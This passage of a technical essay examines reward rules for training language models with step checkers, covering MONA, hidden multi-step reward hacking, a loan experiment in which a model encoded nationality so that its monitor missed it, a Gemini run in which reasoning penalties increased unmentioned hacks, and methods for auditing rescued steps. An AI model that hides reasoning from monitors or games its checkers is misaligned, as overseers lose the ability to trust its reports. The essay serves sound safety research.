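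Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on two tasks for a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second step's reward reached the first step.

In the programming task, the model wrote test cases and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how thoroughly they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better.

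In the loan task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor, because the rewritten text conveyed nationality in a form the monitor missed. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the application, this model's score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and the same change didn't affect its score.

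Another version of the loan experiment is the closest to training with a step checker. The researchers kept the shortsighted optimization but had a frozen copy of a model read the rewritten application and make the loan decision. The result of that decision became the approval for the rewriting step. Reward hacking returned. The model in training could no longer coordinate with its own later decision, but it learned to pass the information to the frozen model instead.

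Labels from sampled continuations have the same structure. In mathematics, the completer has no forbidden information to receive, so the loan result doesn't directly imply a problem as troubling there. But the experiment shows that a score for a single step can still reward whatever produces good results later.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of forming approval roughly from safest to least safe. The reward rules for problems with checkable answers fit on the same scale:

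| Source of the approval | Closest counterpart for checkable problems |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the step would help the overseer finish the task | A person approves a step only if they could continue from it |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the model | A step checker trained on human labels |
| A stronger predictor makes that judgment for the overseer | A larger model as judge |
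| The overseer or a model finishes the task in a simulation, and the result counts | Labels from sampled continuations |
| The actual result counts, as in ordinary reinforcement learning | Answer rewards, and a full override when the answer is right |

An override therefore combines two distant rows, using the checker's judgment when the answer is wrong and the actual result when the answer is right. Human labels are not fully independent of the result either, since the people who labeled steps for Lightman and colleagues could see the correct final answer.

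The experiments were small demonstrations. Each language task had only two steps, and the researchers told the programming model to write bad solutions so that training had something to improve. The results show that hidden multi-step hacks can arise under ordinary training and that MONA can prevent them, but not how often such hacks would arise in practice.

### Good steps that an overseer wouldn't approve in advance

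MONA's drawback is that a model trained with it won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognize. In the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players at first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to learn with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people.

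The checker scored B's elimination argument 0.1, even though the argument led to the correct answer. This is a small-scale version of AlphaGo's Move 37, which looked like a mistake to experts but worked. An override can preserve such a step because the verified answer takes precedence over the checker's score.

Ordinary work, not just surprising brilliance, can be hard to approve in advance. Suppose step 14 of a long proof defines a function that becomes useful only at step 30. To approve this function over a hundred similar ones, an overseer would have to see where the proof is going, which could take nearly as much work as finding the proof. A checker with less time or context will tend to approve steps that merely look sensible. The final answer provides some of the missing information with almost no extra work.

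Steps that resolve the model's own doubts are even harder for a checker to judge. A model that is unsure of the elimination argument might test it on a tournament with four players. The test is useful if the model was unsure and a waste of time if it wasn't, but a checker that sees only the text can't tell which. It can reward tests that would have helped the checker, but those may not be the ones that help the model.

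Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. They think it is most valuable when outcome measures are imperfect and nobody can reliably judge the model's steps. For now they prefer more monitoring, and they leave for later work which kinds of approval best balance safety against creativity.

### How far the argument applies to mathematics

The *MONA* paper explains that Move 37 turned out well because Go has a perfectly specified reward. In Go, a strange move that wins is a good move. When the reward might be wrong, a strange strategy that scores well could be a discovery or exploit a mistake in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which.

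A mathematics problem with a known answer is much closer to Go than to the loan task, because nothing the model writes in step 2 can change the reference answer of 63. An early step also can't change how hard a later step's evaluation is, as the first step did in the programming task. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending where the model receives a reward or a response it could react to. By that definition, a tournament solution written in one go is a single step, so C's lucky answer would be a single-step hack, which MONA doesn't prevent unless the designer divides the solution further.

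People can also check a mathematical argument without predicting anything about the world. If the checker rejects B's second step and the answer is right, a reader can tell whether the step is valid by reading it. By contrast, an overseer who misjudges a business plan may not find out for years.

The comparison with Go is still imperfect because a Go program is trained to win, while a model is trained on the tournament problem to learn a method that works on other problems, not to learn that the answer is 63. The answer check is almost always right about the answer, but it doesn't measure the method, so C earns full reward as a flawed success. A proof in a formal language is closer to Go because a program checks every inference, including the reasoning that leads to the answer.

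In mathematics with fixed reference answers, the argument gives little reason to fear that an override will teach a model to corrupt its own evaluation, but it does give reason to expect methods that get the right answer for reasons nobody has examined. The argument is more serious for agents that write their own tests, edit the files that a test reads or persuade a model that grades them. An override is much riskier there because the step that the checker rejected may have produced the good result.

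### Penalties that teach a model to stay silent

Keeping the full penalty can also make reasoning harder to inspect. A model that loses reward for writing down a bad step can improve the step, or it can keep relying on the step but leave it out of the text.

Google saw something like the latter during work on its Gemini models. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. They give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the details, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

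- signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%
- terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent
- the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

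The figures also suggest that most hacks remained visible. If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% fall in terminology therefore probably means that the model wrote less about many of the hacks it still mentioned.

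Step checkers in mathematics create similar pressure, although a good checker should flag the gap if B omits the elimination argument. A shortcut such as recalling the answer is easier to hide, because the model can write a routine derivation around the number it already has. Models do sometimes produce the right result without any visible source, as in the "Miracle Steps" that Mang and colleagues found.

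An override relieves some of this pressure. When a correct answer cancels the penalty, hiding a step that would be flagged benefits the model only if the solution is wrong. The table shows the share of solutions in which a flag still carries a penalty under a full override, which keeps penalties on all wrong solutions, and under VeriGate, which uses the checker only when every solution in a group is wrong. The figures assume groups of eight in which each solution succeeds independently.

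| Share of solutions that are correct | Full penalty | Full override | VeriGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 90% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 75% | 100% | 25% | less than 0.01% |

On hard problems, a full override removes very little of the pressure to hide rejected steps, because it applies only to correct answers and most solutions are still wrong. Where it does remove that pressure, it also stops discouraging the shortcut. The model can write "I remember that the answer is 63" without losing any reward, so it will keep recalling answers. The step stays visible because training no longer penalizes it, but that helps only if someone reads the text and acts on it.

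Even without the penalty, a model may still conceal what it is using. In one run of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality. It still passed the information on covertly instead of mentioning it. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. In that case the reward for good decisions was enough to produce concealment, whereas in Google's run the penalty on the reasoning seems to have caused it.

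Both results count against the common practice of penalizing the text of individual steps while applying the final-answer reward to every step. Farquhar and colleagues advise against combining a monitor-like reward with ordinary long-horizon training unless the developer can tolerate encoded reasoning. CAPO and similar rules use this combination, with the step checker as the monitor. Canceling the penalty in correct solutions weakens the combination but doesn't remove it.

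How much this matters depends on how well a model can control its reasoning text. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. If a model reasons at length before presenting a solution, a designer could have the step checker grade only the presented solution. The earlier reasoning would then not be penalized directly, though training on the presented solution could still influence it.

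### Whether the written steps drive the answer

A model's reasoning steps can be readable and valid but irrelevant to its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to test whether training on final answers alone gives the written reasoning a real role. A full override rewards correct solutions in the same way, so their results are relevant to what an override might do.

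Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's confidence in its final answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token k, make the model answer at once, and record p_k, the probability of the answer it eventually gave. They compare p_k with p_T, the probability after all T tokens, and average the differences:

CIR = (1/T) × the sum over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

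JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities match and grows as the difference between them increases. If CIR is zero, the model assigned its answer the same probability at the start as at the end.

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could get the answer from the text. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if its two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

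In the main experiment, researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, including geometry, matrix manipulation and small sudokus. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 and SR fell on 17. Eighteen ended training with a CIR below 0.1. On some, the model learned to write vague plans instead of working through the operations. When the researchers trained a different model, Llama 3.2-3B, on a number puzzle called futoshiki, its reasoning ended up consisting only of "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the instructions.

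Yu and colleagues suspected that their main model could solve many of these puzzles without written reasoning, so they trained it to answer directly. On puzzles where both measures ended below 0.15, the reasoning model was about 5 percentage points less accurate than the direct one. On puzzles where at least one measure ended high, it was 18 points more accurate. So the written steps seem to stop mattering mainly on puzzles the model can solve without them.

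A low CIR can also have an innocent explanation. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.1 before working it out and 0.9 afterwards. Using natural logarithms:

| When the model works out the answer | CIR |
|---|---|
| Before it writes anything | 0 |
| A quarter of the way through, followed by checking | 0.09 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.28 |

In the middle row, the reasoning produced the answer, but the long check afterwards lowers the average to below 0.1. Given the comparison with direct answers, such checks probably don't explain most of the low scores in the study, but they matter when applying CIR to models that check their work.

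Yu and colleagues ran the same training on the hardest level of the MATH dataset. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. On the puzzles, both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Training on answers can evidently make the answer depend more on the written reasoning when the problem requires it, so an override on hard mathematics need not make the steps irrelevant to the answer. That is more likely to happen on easy problems and on problems whose answers the model has memorized.

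The study has no condition with a step checker, so it can't show that keeping the penalty would do better. It might not, because step scores measure whether the written steps are valid, and a model can write valid steps that it didn't use to reach its answer. In the tournament example, a model that remembers the answer, 63, and writes out solution A would get 0.9 from the checker on every step.

CIR and SR have the reverse limitation, because C could score well on both despite its false step. C's answer depends on that step, and another model could add 32 and 31 to get 63. A designer therefore couldn't rely on either measure to reward B and not C.

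Two remedies worked in the study. In one, the researchers first trained the model to imitate a few worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini, and then trained on answers as before. On eight puzzles where both measures had been close to zero, the approximate results at the end were:

| Worked solutions | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
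| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without worked solutions to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

The other remedy adds one of the measures to the reward:

reward = answer reward + β × CIR

or the same formula with SR in place of CIR. Training on either measure generally improved both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer reward alone. A model might raise SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also tried a stricter version that strips out paraphrases of the question. The gains remained. CIR invites a different trick, since a model could raise it by delaying any commitment to the answer until the last few words. A team that adds CIR to its reward would want to look for solutions that have become longer without becoming clearer.

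These rewards are easy to combine with an override because neither depends on the step checker's verdict. A designer can cancel the penalty on B's second step and still reward the solution for reasoning that leads to the answer.

### One model to solve and another to explain

In a prover-verifier game, a model learns to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can check. Earlier work found that a model trained this way reached 60% accuracy on grade-school mathematics, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tries to avoid this loss by separating solving the problem from writing a checkable solution, so the same text doesn't have to serve both purposes.

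The solver is first trained on correct answers alone and then frozen. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution so that the verifier can check it, keeping the same final answer. The translator also plays an opposing role, in which it sees the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a wrong one. The translator and verifier train in alternating rounds, and the verifier learns to tell the two kinds of argument apart. When the solver is wrong, the translator must still keep the wrong answer, but its reward falls as its argument becomes more convincing than the average attempt.

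On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator's versions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained to both solve and translate reached only 22.3%. That gap may overstate the benefit of dividing the work, because the single model had to write its proof without reasoning first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could account for part of the drop in accuracy.

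Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, and 99.8% of the translations met this standard. The standard doesn't measure whether a translation follows the solver's reasoning. If the solver wrote C, the translator could turn it into A, and the translation would still count as faithful. A reader would see a sound proof that the tournament needs 63 games and wouldn't learn that the solver believed the champion plays twice. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

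The same division could keep the answer check and the step checker from conflicting. A designer could train the solver with the answer check alone, which amounts to a full override, and apply the step checker's full penalty only to the translator. If the step checker wrongly rejected the elimination argument, the translator would learn to explain the tournament round by round, while the solver kept its better method. No published experiment seems to have tested this with a step checker. The setup would suit someone who wants a proof they can verify, but not someone who wants to know how the solver thinks.

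### Which changes help with which kind of opacity

The table shows how the three kinds of opacity apply to the main options. The entries are judgments based on the evidence above, since no experiment has compared these options directly.

| Option | Steps nobody can follow | Steps that don't drive the answer | Rewards nobody can trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full step penalty | Discourages those that the checker flags | May push real reasoning out of the text | Leaves a score for each step |
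| Override in the reward rule | Allows them when the answer is right | Removes some pressure to hide | Traceable if the log keeps the canceled penalty |
| Checker retrained on answers | Allows them once they succeed often | Little effect | Makes tracing harder |
| Abstention | Allows those that the checker cannot judge | Removes pressure on uncertain steps only | Traceable if the log marks abstentions |
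| Approval in foresight, as in MONA | Discourages them most strongly | Little effect within a step | Helps if the overseer records reasons |
| Worked solutions before training | Helps | Helps | No effect |
| Rewards for CIR or SR | SR helps somewhat | Helps most directly | Adds another term to explain |
| Separate translator | Gives the reader a clearer version | Doesn't reveal the solver's reasoning | No effect on the solver's rewards |

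Abstention leaves the checker's confident penalties in place, but the steps on which a checker abstains are likely to include those that people would also find hardest to follow. If the answer is right, masking such a step has the same effect as an override. Under MONA, by contrast, an overseer would withhold approval until they could see why the step was useful.

Abstention also leaves a more informative record than an override. It shows that the checker had little basis for judging the step, whereas a canceled flag shows that the checker disagreed with the verified answer. Neither record explains why the step works. If the checker abstains on B's second step, the log can show a reader where to look, but the reader still has to work out that every game eliminates one player.

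## Auditing a training run that uses an override

To find out whether an override mostly rescues steps like B's or like C's, a team has to record the rescued steps and have people read some of them.

### What to record

The log should contain enough to reconstruct each decision. In a run that normally uses the lowest step score but gives every correct solution full reward, the entry for B's second step might look like this:

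| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step score and checker version | 0.1, version 1 |
| Checker's uncertainty (standard deviation) | 0.18 |
| Problem difficulty (share of the group that was correct) | 3 of 4 |
| Advantage with the full penalty | −0.58 |
| Advantage with the override | +0.58 |

The last row matters because a rescued step can still have a negative advantage, as happens under CAPO. The share of correct solutions changes as the model improves, so the team should also save the starting model's success rate as a fixed measure of difficulty.

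The log should also include a random sample of correct solutions with no flagged steps. In *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder et al., 2025), experts labeled every step of 300 model-written solutions to engineering problems. Two automatic checks together found only 36% of the flawed steps that the experts marked in solutions with correct answers, so an audit of only flagged steps would have missed the rest.

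### What a rising rescue rate can mean

The rescue rate is the share of correct solutions that contain at least one rescued step. Dividing by all solutions instead would make the rate rise whenever accuracy rose.

A rising rate has at least three possible causes. The model may have found valid methods that the checker doesn't recognize, it may be producing more flawed successes, or its writing may have moved so far from the checker's training data that flags of every kind have become less reliable. With invented rates, all three can look the same:

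| | Correct solutions that are flawed | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Rescue rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 10% | 80% | 10% | 17% | 47% |
| New valid methods | 10% | 80% | 20% | 26% | 31% |
| More flawed successes | 23% | 80% | 10% | 26% | 70% |
| Checker left behind | 10% | 50% | 23% | 26% | 19% |

If the cause is more flawed successes, the team should restore some of the penalty. In the other two cases, the penalty would mostly fall on sound solutions.

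A team can test whether a checker is losing accuracy as the model changes by pairing right and wrong solutions and measuring how often the checker gives the right one the higher score. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this during training in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. A frozen checker started with high accuracy and gradually got worse, while checkers that kept learning from the model's new solutions improved. The test needs only final answers, so a team can run it on every batch. But it doesn't test individual flags, so a checker that mostly judges the final answer could pass it.

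If the checker is also learning, rescoring a saved batch of early solutions shows how much of the change comes from the checker.

The overall rate can also rise because the model starts solving harder problems. Suppose the rate is 10% on easy problems and 40% on hard ones. If hard problems grow from 10% to 30% of the correct solutions, the overall rate rises from 13% to 19% although neither rate has changed. Plotting the rate separately for each difficulty level avoids this confusion.

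The rescue rate can fall even when training is going wrong. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a rule that sets the advantage to zero for flagged steps in correct solutions and for approved steps in failed ones. The model learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps. The checker found few of the errors in these long solutions, so the rule rarely applied. In another failure, solutions shrank to a single step. The number of steps per solution should therefore be on the same chart as the rescue rate.

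### Having experts read a sample

Reviewers should judge each step without seeing its score or knowing whether the checker flagged it. They should label each step as valid, invalid but not needed for the answer, or invalid with the answer relying on it. A solution is a flawed success only if it has a step of the third kind. In the study by Gull and colleagues, 175 of the 178 incorrect steps behind correct answers were calculation slips, and a solution can contain a slip that its answer doesn't rely on.

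Asking for one verdict on the whole solution works less well. Knowing whether the final answer was right was almost enough to predict whether those experts would call a solution sound, so such verdicts may add little to the answer check. Even a careful verdict on a step can't show whether the model used that step to reach the answer. Testing that requires a measure such as CIR.

The same study's review process is a useful model for the audit. Three experts labeled each solution, wrote a reason for every rejection and relabeled a few solutions without seeing their earlier verdicts. They then settled 255 disputed steps in another blind round. Their agreement on steps was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When other experts reviewed the benchmark's problem templates, the researchers secretly added defective templates, all of which the experts rejected. A team can plant false steps in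 the same way, and adding valid steps would help catch reviewers who reject too much.

Suppose the experts find that 20 of 100 rescued steps are invalid and that the answers rely on them. With p = 0.2, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The result is roughly 13% to 29%. More reviews narrow the interval slowly:

| Steps reviewed | Invalid | 95% interval |
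|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 9% to 39% |
| 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% |
| 400 | 80 | 16% to 24% |

The formula assumes that the steps are independent, which steps from the same problem usually aren't. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that one checker's errors cluster within groups, though it couldn't separate shared mistakes from differences in difficulty. Either cause makes repeated samples from one group less informative. If m steps come from each problem and their verdicts have correlation ρ, n steps are worth about

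n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With five steps from each of 20 problems and a correlation of 0.3, 100 reviews are worth about 45, and the interval widens to 11% to 34%. Taking one step from each of 100 problems avoids the loss.

A team may want to oversample steps that are unusual or that the checker was unsure about, but it then has to weight the results by each group's share of the rescued steps. Suppose a run rescued 900 steps on numeric problems and 100 on multiple-choice ones, and experts review 50 of each. If 5 of the numeric steps and 30 of the multiple-choice steps are invalid, the sample is 35% invalid, but the estimate for the whole run is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%.

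The few reviews of this kind give little reason to trust flags by default. In the engineering study, about three in four of the flags the best step checker raised in correct answers were false. A general-purpose model acting as judge was right in 7 of 15 cases, so its true rate could plausibly be from 25% to 70%.

### Changing the override by problem type

The review measures the chance that a rescued step is really wrong, which otherwise has to come from Bayes' rule and assumed error rates. The team can then compare it with the thresholds given earlier, which were 50% if penalizing B and rescuing C do equal harm, and one in three if rescuing C is twice as harmful. Here are three invented reviews of 100 rescued steps each:

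| Problem type | Invalid | 95% interval | If the harms are equal | If rescuing C is twice as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, numeric answers | 20 | 13% to 29% | Keep the override | Keep the override |
| Combinatorics, numeric answers | 45 | 36% to 55% | Review more steps | Restore the penalty |
| Mixed topics, multiple choice | 70 | 60% to 78% | Restore the penalty | Restore the penalty |

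Shrinking the penalty may change nothing in groups where every answer is right. If the review shows that the checker's confident flags are usually right, restoring the penalty only for those flags is more reliable.

A team that divides its problems into 20 types should expect about one of the 20 intervals to miss the true rate by chance. It should review a fresh sample before changing the rule for a type that stands out, and repeat the review afterward because a new reward alters what the model writes.

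### Testing with a second step checker

Expert review is slow, so a team may also want to score the model's solutions with a separate step checker that wasn't used in training. If the model has learned to exploit the checker used in training, its solutions should score much lower with the separate checker.

Agrawal and colleagues ran this test on VeriGate. They trained with a step checker from Qwen and then scored the solutions with Math-Shepherd's checker as well:

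| Training reward | Score from training checker | Score from outside checker | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step checker only | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The outside score was about one fifteenth of the training checker's score for the checker-only model and about 70% of it for VeriGate. This is good evidence that the checker-only model had learned to write what its own checker scored highly, especially since hardly any of its answers were right. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which models trained on step checkers earned scores above 0.9 while their accuracy stayed near zero. It attributes 43% of the gain in reward to style.

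Agrawal and colleagues also take VeriGate's higher score from an outside checker, Math-Shepherd, as a sign of better reasoning, but this is less convincing. Math-Shepherd was trained to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer, and more than 98% of these answers were wrong. An accurate score would be close to zero, so the lower score of 0.03 may be the better estimate. The test also provides almost no evidence about overrides, because an override can rescue a step only if the answer is correct.

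The bigger problem for an override is that both checkers may reject the same unfamiliar steps. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared three leading models from different companies as judges of paired responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

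Suppose two step checkers both have the rates in the "Start of training" row above, so a flag from either one is right 47% of the time. If the checkers err independently, they are right 88% of the time when both flag a solution. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56 among sound solutions and also among flawed ones, they are right 57% of the time when both flag a solution, because the second checker repeats 60% of the first one's false rejections.

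Choosing a different type of checker may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they are accurate or have the same developer or base architecture. Mixing strong and weak judges helped in the study by Hossain and colleagues, where adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the independent evidence, from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8.

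Some evidence suggests that judges don't share most of their errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on programming tasks. But a low overlap doesn't prove that the errors are independent. If two judges each erred independently on 20% of items, both would be wrong on only 11% of the items that at least one got wrong.

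Comparing checkers trained on different labels can also help an audit. In the base-three example from *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, a checker trained on corrected labels gave a high score to the valid conversion that the original checker had rejected.

The second checker is most useful for choosing which steps people should read. Steps on which the checkers disagree are good candidates, but the sample also needs steps that both reject, because a mistake the checkers share would appear there. Testing a checker on a claim and its negation can also reveal errors. If it rejects both "each game eliminates exactly one player" and the negation, one verdict must be wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that such tests miss a shared error that is internally consistent.

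### Choosing a model to help with the review

A stronger model can review far more steps than people can, if it is good at finding flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer. The PRIME benchmark tests this ability. It is unrelated to Cui and colleagues' PRIME training method.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, collected model-written solutions to university-level problems in science, mathematics and engineering. In an annotated collection covering 2,500 problems, 17% of all responses reached the right answer through a flawed derivation. For the benchmark, they kept 2,530 solutions that were hard to judge, and 18 experts labeled both the answer and the derivation. The last column below covers only correct answers with flawed derivations:

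| Reviewing model | Accuracy on the whole benchmark | Flawed derivations caught behind correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 73.3% | 4.7% |
| SCI-Verifier-4B | 74.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 29.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6% | 45.9% |

CompassVerifier and SCI-Verifier specialize in checking final answers and, unsurprisingly, rarely catch bad reasoning. Their overall scores are only a few points below Qwen3-8B's, so the overall score can badly mislead someone choosing a model to review rescued steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 88.6%, but the paper doesn't give its result on the flawed derivations.

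The comparison may be unfair to GPT-OSS-120B because the researchers used that model to select the hard cases. They had it judge each solution eight times and kept only those on which its verdicts varied, which partly explains a result near 50%. The last column also ignores false rejections, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%.

The benchmark's training experiments used the opposite rule to an override, rewarding a solution only if its answer was right and GPT-OSS-120B judged its derivation sound. Compared with rewarding answers alone, this raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for an 8B model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for a 14B model. However, the 14B model's accuracy on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, fell from 41.3% to 31.6%.

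The gains also depended on the reviewing model. With Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B as reviewer, the 14B model averaged about 42%, slightly below the 43.2% it reached when GPT-OSS-120B checked only the answers. The smaller reviewers are also worse at checking answers, which could explain some of the gap. Still, a team with a weak reviewer has little reason to stop using the override.

Across five reviewer models, the overall PRIME benchmark score predicted average accuracy after training very well (R² of at least 0.92). Five reviewers are too few to show that the score will work as well for others. A team can reasonably use PRIME to shortlist reviewers and then test them on its own expert-reviewed steps. That test should include misstated rules. When Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in reasoning that led to correct answers, each of four model judges marked at most about a third of them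 as errors.

### Choices by setting

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems with numeric answers, so the other rows of the table below are more tentative. For code, the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists Posterior-GRPO, in which the result of running the program determines whether the reasoning can earn a process reward. Some training methods, including Cui and colleagues' PRIME, give partial reward for passing some tests. An override should require the program to pass every test, since a program that fails one is not a correct answer.

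| Setting | Rule the evidence favors | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric answers | Override flags in correct solutions, and penalize flawed successes only if a tested reviewer is reliable on them | Experts find that a growing share of rescued steps is invalid |
| Multiple choice | Avoid a full override because answers are easy to guess, and require a sound derivation as well | Accuracy drops sharply when the options are removed |
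| Unit-tested code | Override only if all tests pass, and keep penalties for tampering with tests | Scores rise on the training tests but not on hidden ones |
| Formal proofs | Let the proof checker overrule the step checker | Accepted proofs rely on added assumptions or prove a different statement |
| No answer check | Use abstention and expert review, since no override is possible | The training checker's scores rise while experts' or an outside checker's fall |
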